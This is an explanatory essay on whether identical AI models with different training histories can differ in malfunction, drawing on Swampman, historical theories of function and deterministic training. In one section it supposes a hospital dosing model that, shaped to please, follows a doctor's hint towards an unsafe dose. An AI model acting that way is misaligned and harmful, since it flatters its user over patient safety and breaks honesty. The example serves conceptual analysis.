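# Identical AI models with different training histories: can one malfunction while its duplicate does not?

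## Swampman and the question of two identical AI models

Swampman, from a thought experiment that the American philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987, is an exact physical copy of a living man that forms by accident and so has no past. Philosophers use the case to ask how much of what a thing is depends on its origin. AI models raise the same question in a more realistic form. A model's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, and two models can have identical lists that were produced differently, through training, copying or, in principle, chance. Suppose two developers end up with identical models, but one was training for a job the model cannot do and the other for exactly the job it does. The first developer's model seems to malfunction while the second's does not, even though the two are internally identical.

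### Davidson's story

Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. His body is reduced to its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into his physical replica, made of different molecules. The replica walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson denies that the replica recognises his friends, since it has never met them, or that it means anything by the word "house", since it never learned the word. He does not see how it could have any thoughts at all.

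Davidson used the story in an argument about self-knowledge. He held that what people's words and thoughts are about depends partly on their past dealings with the world, and he wanted to explain how people can still know their own minds. He accepted that an accidental or artificial being could come to think, but Swampman would first need time to acquire the right kind of past.

Others had imagined accidental doubles before Davidson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Christopher Boorse in 1976 described a population of rabbits that forms by chance, and argued that their parts would still have functions. Ruth Millikan described an accidental human double in 1984. In *On Swampkinds* (2014), Millikan distinguishes her concern from Davidson's. He cared that the replica had not spent years learning words and meeting people, while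 she cared more that it had no ancestors, so natural selection had not shaped its brain or other organs.

### From minds to organs

Ancestry matters to Millikan because it is linked to function, which is what a thing is supposed to do, not just anything it happens to do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. An influential family of theories explains the difference by history. Hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners survive and reproduce, while the noise contributed nothing. A thing's selected-effect function is the past effect that explains why it was kept or reproduced. These theories allow for malfunction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because of what earlier pineal glands did.

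In real animals, history and present structure almost always come together, so theories that base function on history agree about nearly every case with theories that base it on structure. Swampman became the standard test because he has all of the structure and none of the history. Many philosophers think history-based theories fail this test. In an informal survey of colleagues for the conference talk *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, he was the most important reason they gave for rejecting teleosemantics, the view that thoughts get their content from biological functions. Defenders of history-based theories have replies, but the test is fair in that their theories do have the consequence people find hard to believe.

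The Swampman story bears most clearly on malfunction if the original man is sick. Suppose his heart has a leaking valve and the lightning produces a replica with the same leak. The replica will be short of breath on the stairs, and the same operation would help him. But if functions come from a history of selection, the replica's heart does not malfunction, because it has no function to fail at. Millikan accepts this for every organ Swampman has. On her view, his organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to an observer's interests, and if his brain would make a good soup for cannibals, then making soup is as much its function as thinking.

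The closest published case is in *Swamp Disabilities* (Gamester, 2025), which imagines an accidental replica of the blind musician Stevie Wonder. On the historical view, the replica's eyes are not dysfunctional, so anyone who defines disability as biological dysfunction must conclude that he is not disabled, although he lives exactly as Wonder would have lived. Gamester finds this conclusion unacceptable and objects to the definition of disability, but he does not reject the historical view of function for other purposes.

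He also describes a case closer to that of AI models. "Blumans" are an imaginary species whose members look exactly like blind humans, but no bluman ancestor could ever see, and their eye-like organs either do something else or do nothing. On the historical view, a blind human's eyes malfunction, but those of a physically identical bluman do not. Unlike Swampman, the bluman has a history, but it differs from the human's. Identical AI models can fit either case. One might have a history while the other arose by accident, or both might have histories that point to different functions.

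The philosopher Fred Dretske described a machine version of the Swampman case, in which a storm in a junk yard assembles a double of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its fuel gauge does not move with the fuel level. Dretske held that there is no basis for calling the gauge broken, because nobody designed it to do anything.

### Weights, training and intrinsic duplicates

Unlike a car's designers, the makers of an AI model mostly do not decide what each part is for. Current models are neural networks, which are fixed patterns of arithmetic (the architecture) containing adjustable numbers (the weights). During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures how far each output is from the target, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

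The smallest possible network has one weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. To train it to double numbers, a developer can show it the input 1 with the target 2. If *w* starts at 0 and each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, *w* moves to 0.4, then 0.72, then 0.976, and so on towards 2. Large models have billions of weights and a more elaborate procedure, but developers still choose the data, the objective and the method, and training determines the weights.

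A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. According to Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, a reply depends only on the model's weights, the text so far (its context) and the random draw, unless an experimenter intervenes inside the model. Training history therefore affects a reply only through the weights it produced.

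Two models are *intrinsic duplicates* if they have the same architecture, weights, number format and running code. All four must match. The same weights in a different architecture would compute something else. The number format determines how precisely the computer stores each value, so a coarser format could change a weight of 0.7312 to 0.73.

"The same running code" has to include the same order of operations, because computers round their results as they go and the order can change the answer. If an ordinary computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off so that the software always chose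 the most probable token. The model gave 80 different answers, mainly because the number of requests the server processed together varied with traffic, which changed the order of the arithmetic. After the researchers rewrote the code to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Duplicates may differ in everything else, including their pasts, owners, prompts (the standing instructions that a model reads before it answers) and software tools. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and they ask whether the law should count one agent or eighteen, each with its own tasks and memory. Such copies will soon behave differently because they read different text. Duplicates may also differ in the running statistics that a training program keeps from one update to the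 next. Schulz and Scheuber point out that these statistics affect the next update but not the model's replies, so two duplicates could answer alike today and diverge if someone resumed their training.

On the same input, however, duplicates must produce the same probabilities. Every number in the calculation comes from the input, from the weights or from an earlier step. Since both models start with the same numbers and perform the same operations in the same order, they hold the same values after the first step, therefore also after the second, and so on to the last, which gives the probabilities for the next token. The argument then repeats for each further token. The probability of a whole reply is a product,

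P(reply | input) = P(token 1 | input) × P(token 2 | input, token 1) × …

and every factor is the same for both models, so the product is too.

Two duplicates can still give different single replies, just as two fair coins can land differently, so Schulz and Scheuber insist on comparing repeated runs rather than single answers. This variation can be removed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets a user fix the seed, the number that starts the random draw, for each request. If the order of arithmetic is also fixed, two duplicates would give the same reply word for word.

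### Malfunction and three things that resemble it

People use "malfunction" loosely in discussions of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both unreliable systems and loss of human control over AI under "Risks from malfunctions". That grouping may be sensible for sorting risks, but it is too coarse for a question about duplicates.

Suppose a hospital model that recommends drug doses has all the relevant facts but gets the calculation wrong and recommends twice the safe amount. If its function is to recommend safe doses, this is a *malfunction*, which means that it has a function and fails, or is unable, to perform it.

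Or perhaps nobody ever trained the model, and someone filled its weights with random numbers that by a fluke produce what looks like medical advice. On the historical view, such a model has no function, like Swampman's heart, and so it cannot malfunction. Its advice could kill a patient, and the hospital should certainly switch it off, but it would not be failing at anything it was supposed to do.

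A third possibility is that the model calculates correctly but picked up in training a tendency to please whoever is asking, and the doctor had hinted at a high dose. The model is then *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues something its developers did not want. Arbel and colleagues describe misalignment as a gap between what humans want and what AIs do. Whether a misaligned model also malfunctions depends on where functions come from. If training rewarded pleasing the doctor, one could argue that the model is doing what training shaped it to do.

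Finally, the patient's chart may have left out a kidney disease, and the dose would have been right for the patient the chart describes. In that case the model made a *mistake* because it lacked information. Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*, defend a similar distinction for animals with the example of a broody hen that tries to hatch a golf ball. The hen makes a mistake because hens cannot tell golf balls from eggs, but no part of it has suffered the damage, disease or breakdown that they require for a malfunction. The dose model lacks a fact rather than an ability, but nothing in it has broken either. A mistake can also result from a malfunction, as when a colour-blind person misjudges a colour.

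These distinctions matter because some differences between duplicates are easy to explain. If two developers want different things from identical models, one model may be misaligned and the other not. If two duplicates read identical charts for two patients, only one of whom has the unrecorded disease, only one duplicate makes a mistake. We can accept both results without a theory of function. A difference in malfunction is harder to explain, because malfunction seems to be a fault in the model itself, and duplicates share all their internal features.

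### The question and three answers

One developer trains the one-weight network to double its input and gets *w* = 2. Another trains an identical network to halve its input, which requires *w* = 0.5, but something goes wrong in training and this network also ends up with *w* = 2. Given an input of 3, both networks return 6, which is what the first developer wanted, but the second wanted 1.5. If the two networks also share their number format and running code, they are intrinsic duplicates. The problem is whether the second network is malfunctioning even though the first is not.

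Philosophers would put the question as whether malfunction *supervenes* on a model's internal makeup, meaning that if two models have the same makeup, either both malfunction or neither does. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies Swampman to a related question in machine learning, whether a model's internal states can represent anything without the right historical origin. Malfunction can be discussed separately, because even a network that only multiplies by 2 can raise the question of malfunction, whether or not it represents anything.

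On one view, whether a model malfunctions depends on its training history, so duplicates can differ if their training selected them for different things. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) contains a version of the underlying idea, that a set of weights has its function because of its role in reducing error during training. On another view, malfunction depends on internal organisation. The parts of duplicates contribute in the same way to the same capacities, so either both models malfunction or neither does. A third possibility is that malfunction depends on an outside standard, so that a model malfunctions when it falls short of what people intend, specify or legally expect of it. Duplicates can then differ even if their training was identical.

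## How two models can end up with the same weights

The second developer's network reached *w* = 2 only because its training went wrong. Such an accident is easy to construct with one weight, but a large model has billions, and all of them must match to the last bit for two models to be intrinsic duplicates. Copying a file routinely produces such a match. Repeating a training run can also produce one, but only with special care. Distillation and merging produce one in a few special cases, and pure chance could do so only in principle.

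### Copying and restoring

Copying a weights file preserves every bit, and such copies are common. *ZipLLM* (2025), a study of how to store models in less space, examined 5.6 million model files on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It compared the files' hashes, which are short fingerprints that in practice differ whenever the files differ, and found that about 1.18 million files were exact duplicates. More than 500,000 repositories, roughly a third of the total, contained at least one redundant file, often because a user had re-uploaded a model without changing it. The true number of duplicate models may be higher, since two files with the same weights but different labels inside have different hashes.

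Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given step of training, usually stored with the running statistics used to compute the next update. Loading a checkpoint restores those exact weights, so a developer who trains a model further and dislikes the result can go back. The restored model has the same weights as before the further training, although its training history now includes the decision to undo that training.

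A training run resumed from a checkpoint produces the same weights as an uninterrupted run only if the arithmetic also matches. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about 8 billion weights for 200 steps, stopping and reloading it every 40 steps. On a single graphics processor (GPU), the interrupted run's loss, a measure of the model's error, was identical to the uninterrupted run's at every step. When they changed how the work was split among GPUs after each reload and used non-exact arithmetic, the losses began to differ at step 41, just after the first change, and the gap reached 4.2%.

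### Repeating a training run

Two training runs must produce the same final weights if they use the same starting weights, the same data in the same order, the same random choices and the same arithmetic. Developers can control the first three by recording the starting weights, the data order and the random seeds. The arithmetic is harder to control because the order of additions affects rounding, and GPUs do not always keep that order fixed.

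*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on a large language model, explains where differences between otherwise identical training runs usually start. When a GPU calculates how to change the weights, many small processors each compute part of a sum and add it to a shared total. The order in which they do so can vary from run to run, which can change the result. To prevent this, DeepSeek's engineers gave each processor a separate total and then added the totals in a fixed order.

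A run that repeats exactly on one machine may not repeat on another. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons besides the order of addition. Some chips compute *a* × *b* + *c* in a single operation that rounds once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Some chips treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same seed produces different random numbers on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU and an ordinary processor.

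Their team wrote software that imposes one convention in each case and used it to train a model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can replay any step of that training on consumer hardware and get the same bits as the original cluster of machines. Replaying the whole run on one machine would take far too long, so they propose that many people each check some of the steps. Training this way was about five times slower than with well-optimised ordinary software.

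Rhyner and colleagues found a method with lower overhead for one 4-bit number format. Their software makes the sums exact, so the order of addition no longer affects the result. They trained the same 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips, and the hashes of the final weights matched. With the manufacturers' usual software, the losses on the two kinds of chip differed from the first step, by as much as 20%. The exact method increased the time per step by 12% to 61% for larger inputs.

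Exact repeats are therefore possible in practice, but engineers have to choose them and accept that training may be slower. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training, which gives identical results on every run, as increasingly standard in industry. It also reports that the deterministic setting can slow the backward pass through the model's attention layers by up to 37.9%. This part of training works out how to change the weights that relate tokens to one another. One reason to accept the slowdown is that exact repeats help with debugging. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, in *OpGuard*, describe a system at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, that compares two runs and finds the first point where they differ. Once engineers have controlled the harmless causes of variation, a mismatch is strong evidence of an error. The system has diagnosed more than twenty problems, including hardware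 that silently corrupted data.

An exact repeat of a training run uses the same data, objective and updates as the original. The two models' histories can still differ in what the people who ran the training wanted from it.

### How small differences grow

In networks with more than one layer, a rounding difference in the ninth decimal place usually grows much larger during training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier twice. The two runs were identical except that one starting weight differed by the smallest amount the number format allows, such as the difference between −0.0066514308 and −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, the networks' accuracies were 41.27% and 30.85%. Both finished at about 90%, but when the researchers repeated the experiment many times, the finished networks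 differed from one another about as much as networks that started from entirely different random weights.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when in training this sensitivity arises. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies and disturbed one. They then trained both copies to the end on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness fixed, so any difference between the final networks came from the disturbance. The disturbance was either an extra update computed from a random batch of examples or random noise added to the weights. The smallest disturbances changed a single weight.

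Their simplest measure was the distance between the two final lists of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. They also mixed the two lists, *A* and *B*, in varying proportions and recorded how much worse the mixture performed than the networks it came from. This is the *loss barrier*, the largest value of

L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B)

for any proportion α between 0 and 1, where *L* is the loss. A barrier near zero suggests that the two networks lie in the same valley of low loss, while a high one means that there is a ridge between them. The researchers measured the barrier again after reordering one network's neurons to fit the other's as closely as possible, and they compared the two networks' internal activations.

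In an image classifier with random starting weights, changing even one of them reliably led to a high barrier. The same changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different functions. Networks that had already been trained once were generally much more stable when trained on a new task, although a longer first round of training made some language models less stable.

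This kind of stability is not enough to produce duplicates, because two networks in the same valley can have different weights. Kwok and colleagues found that even pairs with no barrier between them differed in their activations. This may explain an apparent conflict with Summers and Dinneen, who found that the finished networks' accuracy varied nearly as much when randomness began only after 50 of 500 passes through the data as when it was present from the start. Late noise could move a network within its valley without pushing it into another.

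Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, propose an explanation for the sensitivity. Training takes each set of starting weights to some destination, and all the starting points that reach the same destination form its basin. In a *riddled* basin, every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different destination. If basins were solid regions instead, two starting points that were close enough together would nearly always reach the same destination.

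Ly and Gong showed that a network with only four weights meets the known conditions for riddling. They then measured the probability *f* that two starting points a small distance ε apart reach different destinations, and found that *f* was proportional to ε^0.08. Halving this probability would require the starting points to be nearly 6,000 times closer together (2^(1/0.08)).

Ly and Gong also trained about 500,000 larger networks. Their main example was an image classifier trained on deliberately corrupted labels, though they report similar results without the corruption. Changing the last bit of a weight in this classifier led to a different destination in 47.7% of cases, and bringing the starting points closer together did not make this less likely. Pairs of finished networks disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs. Ly and Gong present these results as consistent with riddling in large networks,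 not as proof of it. Smaller learning rates, which make each update smaller, restored reproducibility but usually made the networks perform worse.

Repeating a training run exactly, bit for bit, produces the same weights, because there is no difference for training to amplify. If the repeat differs even slightly, that difference may grow and produce a different model. Two labs that train large models independently, each with its own data and random starting weights, have no realistic chance of reaching the same weights.

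### Distillation and the order of neurons

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to match the outputs of another (the teacher). The student often has a different architecture, so its weights can't be the same as the teacher's. Even with the same architecture, the weights normally differ, because many different sets of weights give the same outputs.

For example, suppose a network has two neurons between its input and its output. Neuron A multiplies the input by 1 and neuron B multiplies it by −1. Each neuron passes on its result if positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output is 3 times A's value plus 1 times B's value. An input of 2 therefore gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, and an input of −2 gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2.

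If we list B before A, the incoming weights change from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) and the outgoing weights from (3, 1) to (1, 3). Every position in the list now holds a different number, but the network computes the same sum. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that any two neurons in the same layer can trade places without changing the output. A layer of *n* neurons has *n*! possible orders, which for 120 neurons is about 7 × 10¹⁹⁸. In some networks, we can also reverse the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron without changing the output.

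Distillation compares only outputs, so it doesn't favour the teacher's weights over others that produce the same outputs. Suppose the model is *y* = *abx*, where *a* and *b* are the weights, and the teacher has *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. If the student starts with *a* = *b* = 0.5, both weights receive the same update at every step and stay equal. With small steps, each approaches √2, or about 1.414. The student then doubles its input as the teacher does, but neither of its weights matches the teacher's. Successful distillation guarantees the teacher's weights only if no other weights give the same outputs, as in the one-weight network.

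If a student model starts as an exact copy of its teacher and trains to match the teacher's output probabilities, its error is zero on every input. Training therefore doesn't change its weights, and the student remains a copy however long it trains.

This result is fragile. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would change the student even without any error. The student would also change if it trained on tokens sampled from the teacher instead of on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose both models give a token a probability of 0.7. The student's probability is 0.3 too low when the token appears and 0.7 too high when it does not. These errors cancel on average, since 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7, but each draw still moves the weights. Starting close to the teacher is not enough either. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier work in which a student that started very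 close to a teacher with random weights ended up quite far from it.

### Merging

Merging combines the weights of several models without training them together. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights, so models with weights (1, 3) and (3, 5) produce (2, 4). Models with weights (0, 4) and (4, 4) also produce (2, 4), so two merged models could be identical even though the four original models were all different. With billions of weights, this would not happen unless somebody arranged it.

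The order of neurons also matters when averaging weights. The two versions of the two-neuron network give the same outputs, but their incoming weights average to (0, 0), so the merged network returns 0 for every input, which is an extreme loss barrier. Kwok and colleagues note that averaging works only when there is no such barrier between the models, which is more likely if both come from the same pretrained model.

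A more realistic way to get identical weights is to add a change to a model's weights and later remove it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually for a narrower task. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 2 to 2.5, the change is 0.5. Developers can store such changes, add them to another model with the same origin, and later subtract them, which restores that model's original weights except for rounding errors.

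Rounding can prevent subtraction from restoring the original weights exactly. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds a change of 4.56 to a weight of 0.123. It stores the sum, 4.683, as 4.68, so subtracting 4.56 leaves 0.12 instead of 0.123. Number formats used in practice often keep more digits, and fine-tuning changes are usually small compared with the weights, so most weights would probably return exactly. But the two models are not duplicates if even one bit differs. A developer can be sure of getting the original back by keeping a copy.

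### Chance

The closest AI equivalent of Swampman is a model whose weights come from a random number generator and happen to match those of a trained model. Even for a small network, the odds are tiny. LeNet-5, which reads handwritten digits, has 61,706 weights, according to *Efficient Neural Network Deployment for Microcontroller* (2020). If we round this to 61,700 weights of 32 bits each, a match requires 1,974,400 bits to agree. If each bit is a fair coin toss, the probability is

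2^(−1,974,400) ≈ 10^(−594,000).

A single weight would match about once in 4.3 billion draws. A trillion draws every second since the Big Bang would total fewer than 10³⁰, which makes almost no difference to the odds of matching the whole network. Counting a match with the neurons in any order would not help much either. LeNet-5's hidden layers have 6, 16, 120 and 84 units, which can be ordered in 6! × 16! × 120! × 84! ways, or about 10³⁴¹. The probability of a match would still be about 10^(−594,000).

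Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, study how likely random weights are to produce a network that behaves like a given trained one. Such networks are much more common than networks with exactly the same weights, but most of them are not intrinsic duplicates.

### The one-weight example in full

With one weight, two different kinds of training can easily lead to the same model. The network computes *y* = *wx*. For an input *x* with target *t*, the loss is half the squared error:

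L = ½(wx − t)².

The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is (*wx* − *t*)*x*. Each update subtracts this slope multiplied by the learning rate, which is 1 in this example:

new w = w − (wx − t)x.

Both developers start with *w* = 0 and make one update, the first aiming to double the input and the second to halve it.

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training example | x = 1, target 2 | x = 2, target 1 |
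| Loss before the update | ½ × 2² = 2 | ½ × 1² = 0.5 |
| Slope | (0 − 2) × 1 = −2 | (0 − 1) × 2 = −2 |
| New weight | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| New output on the same example | 2 | 4 |
| Loss after the update | 0 | ½ × 3² = 4.5 |

The second developer's network starts with half the error but twice the input, so the slopes of the two losses are equal. The same update then reduces the first network's loss to zero and makes the second's nine times as large.

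The second developer's learning rate was too high. With a learning rate η, each update multiplies the gap between *w* and its correct value by 1 − η*x*². For the first developer this is 1 − 1 = 0, so a single update closes the gap. For the second it is 1 − 4 = −3, so *w* goes from 0.5 below its correct value to 1.5 above it. With a learning rate of 0.25, the second network would have reached the correct weight of 0.5 in one update. If both developers continued with a learning rate of 1 and the same examples, the first network's weight would stay at 2, while the second's would move to −4 and then to 14.

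Computers can store all the numbers in this calculation exactly, so the two weights are identical to the last bit. The saved checkpoints also match, since both sequences are 0 followed by 2. Nobody could tell from the checkpoints which example a developer had used. The same difficulty arises in disputes over which data produced a given model.

Two large models trained on different examples could also end up with the same weights if the examples produced the same update at every step. But the updates would have to agree for billions of weights at once, and even a difference in the last bit could lead the two runs to different final weights. In practice, duplicates of large models will nearly always share most of their training history, because one is a copy of the other or because two teams ran exactly the same training.

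## The view that training history decides what counts as malfunction

On the historical view, one of two identical models can malfunction while the other works properly. The argument has four premises.

1. To malfunction is to have a function and to fail, or be unable, to perform it.
2. A thing's function is the past effect that led some process of selection to keep or reproduce it, or its forerunners.
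3. Which effect did so is a fact about the past.
4. Two things can be alike in every internal respect and still have different pasts.

Two duplicates can therefore have different functions, even though they can do exactly the same things. If what they can do is enough for one function but not for the other, only one of them malfunctions. The philosopher Justin Garson, who defends a theory of this kind, holds that history alone determines a trait's function, while the trait's present dispositions determine whether it can perform that function.

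Most of the dispute is about premise 2, which ties function to selection.

### Why function might depend on the past

The philosopher Larry Wright gave the first developed defence of such a theory in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if

- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

Circulating blood meets both conditions, since it results from having a heart and animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood. The thumping noise meets only the first condition, and so does a lucky effect. For example, if a translation model's output happens to make excellent typing practice, that effect results from having the model, but nobody trained or kept the model for that reason.

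Wright's formula has trouble with malfunction, however. Its first condition requires a trait to have the effect that is its function, which seems to rule out secreting melatonin as the function of a pineal gland that secretes none. The second condition is too broad. Wright later conceded a counterexample in which a man grips a live pole and cannot let go because of the current. His grip is there because it lets electricity run through him, but that is not its function. Wright then added that the effect must be a "virtue", which for evolved traits means that it is adaptive.

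Other philosophers dropped the first condition and added natural selection to the second. In 1991 Karen Neander defined the function of an organism's part as whatever parts of that type did that increased the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and thereby caused natural selection to favour the genes for the part. Under this definition, a part's function does not depend on what it can do today, so a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping.

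Millikan treats this as a reason to look to history. Sullivan-Bissett (2017) sets out Millikan's reasoning in *Malfunction Defended*. A category such as "heart" has to include hearts that are diseased, malformed or broken. If a thing's function were whatever it can do now, a heart that lost the ability to pump would also lose the function of pumping, so its inability to pump would not count as a malfunction.

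Garson adds two other advantages. A historical function helps explain why a trait exists. Zebras have stripes partly because stripes deterred biting flies and striped zebras left more offspring. Historical functions also do not depend on what anyone now wants or values. For AI, this means a company could not fix a malfunctioning model by rewriting its product description.

A long history can contain several rounds of selection. Penguins' flippers descend from forelimbs that natural selection once favoured for flight, but flying is no longer their function, so some theorists count only recent selection. The view needs a similar rule for AI models. Suppose a developer first trains a model to continue any text and later trains it to refuse requests for weapon designs. If only recent selection counts, the model fails when it continues such a request instead of refusing, even though continuing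 it was a success by the standard of the earlier training.

Millikan has come to think that true malfunction is very rare. According to Sullivan-Bissett, Millikan holds that most things that fail to perform their functions fail because conditions differ from those in which their forerunners succeeded. On this view, a model that gives a poor answer in a language absent from its training data might be failing without malfunctioning. But the normal conditions also depend on history, so the same prompt could be normal for one duplicate and abnormal for the other.

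### Training as a kind of selection

AI models do not have offspring as zebras do, so the argument applies to them only if training can count as selection. Many defenders of historical theories already accept that learning can. Dretske's work is the usual starting point, and Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system occurs when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one, finds it tasty, and forms a connection between that state and pecking. The connection forms partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present, so Dretske concludes that the state now has the function of indicating them.

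Butlin finds the same process in AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. During training, a pattern of activity comes to correlate with images of pandas. Further training tends to preserve weights that turn this pattern into the answer "panda" and change weights that turn it into something else. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues more generally that features can persist because of their effects through either natural selection or learning from feedback, and that both processes produce functions.

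Butlin also describes a case close to that of duplicates. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to reward, including actions whose reward came several steps later. After training one model to play a game this way, a developer could train a second to imitate it by showing the second model the correct move for each position. Even if the two behaved identically, Butlin would call only the original an agent, because only its training was sensitive to the later consequences of its moves. He adds that a model remains an agent after its developers stop training it, since its outputs still result from that training. By the same reasoning, a model would keep its function after its training ended.

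Garson's own theory covers learning, but it applies only to traits in a population, which creates difficulties for AI. He holds that a trait's function is an activity that caused it to reproduce more, or last longer, than its rivals in that population. Neurons do not reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do. Similarly, a baby may try several cries and keep the piercing one that brings its father.

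The words "in a population" are meant to exclude rocks. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet nobody thinks a rock malfunctions when it erodes. Garson first replied that the rocks are not a population, because the erosion of one does not affect the others. Neander then imagined rocks that grind against each other in the waves. Garson answered that members of a population must affect many others, not just their neighbours, and critics responded with examples of rocks colliding in a landslide or turning in a rock tumbler. Garson now accepts that one version of this criticism calls for a substantial change to his theory.

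Neural networks may not meet the population requirement. Weights do not eliminate each other, since an update changes their values but keeps all of them. A language model's possible replies are better candidates. Their probabilities add up to 1, so an update that makes one reply more likely must make others less likely, and in reinforcement learning the model actually produces different replies. The one-weight network has no such competing outputs. It produces one number, and the training program calculates whether to raise or lower the weight. Shea's account, which treats learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right, is easier to apply to this network than Garson's.

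Another worry is that people design AI training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory that uses functions to explain how thoughts arise from mindless nature cannot rely on selection that already involves thought. A theory of malfunction in AI does not have that aim, so it can allow for developers who choose objectives and discard bad models. Garson likewise accepts that selection can involve conscious choices, as long as the resulting function depends on what happened and not on what people think about it now.

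### What the function belongs to

Training could give a function to the whole model, to a *circuit* (a group of connected parts that together do one job), or to a single weight. The case for the whole model is simple, because training usually measures the error in the model's final output.

Training also calculates a separate slope for each weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the error. But the effect of one weight depends on the others, so having its own slope doesn't necessarily give a weight its own function. In the model *y* = *abx*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, we can say that *b* does the doubling only if we assume that *a* stays at 1. Butlin describes training as preserving combinations of weights, which fits a circuit better than a single weight. Some weights may also barely move from their random starting values, or move without affecting the error. On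 the historical view, these weights would have no function, just as the sound of a heartbeat has none.

A part of a model can have a function that conflicts with the function of the whole. Suppose early training favours a circuit that completes popular sayings, including false ones, and later training rewards the whole model for true answers. When the circuit completes a false saying, it does what early training shaped it to do, but the model fails to do what later training shaped it to do.

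In 2022 the philosopher Harriet Fagerberg objected to Garson's theory because it allows such conflicts. Garson replies that they occur in biology anyway. For example, an antibody may have evolved to attack foreign particles and then, through selection within one body, acquired the function of attacking healthy tissue.

### What training selects for in language models

Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is the most detailed application of these ideas to language models. They ask whether a model that learns only from text can have internal states that are about things in the world. They set two conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, and training must have favoured the state because it carried that information. The second condition gives the state a function, which it can then fail to perform.

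Their simplest argument concerns training after the initial phase of text prediction. Developers commonly have people compare a model's replies, then train it towards the preferred ones. If the raters prefer accurate replies, training favours internal states that help the model get facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that such a model need not be reliable. When it invents a fact, the internal state responsible still has the function of tracking the world but has failed to do so.

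They argue more tentatively that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its internal activity that encode whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When the researchers changed a square inside the model from the opponent's to the current player's, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

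Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the immediate function of these states is to predict the next move, and that they have the further function of tracking the board as a means to prediction. If so, a state that marks an occupied square as empty fails at tracking even when the model then predicts a legal move. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about ordinary language models, because everyday text has no fixed rules like those of a board game.

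*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges this use of selection. It argues that the states of a model trained only to predict text represent which words occur together, and that further training directs those states towards what people believe, as expressed in texts and ratings, rather than towards the world itself. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly argues that a language model derives its connection to the world from human raters.

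The disagreement affects which outputs count as failures. Suppose raters wrongly believe a drug is safe in pregnancy and reward replies that say so. A model that repeats the error has failed if training selected its states for tracking facts, but has functioned properly if training selected them for tracking the raters' beliefs.

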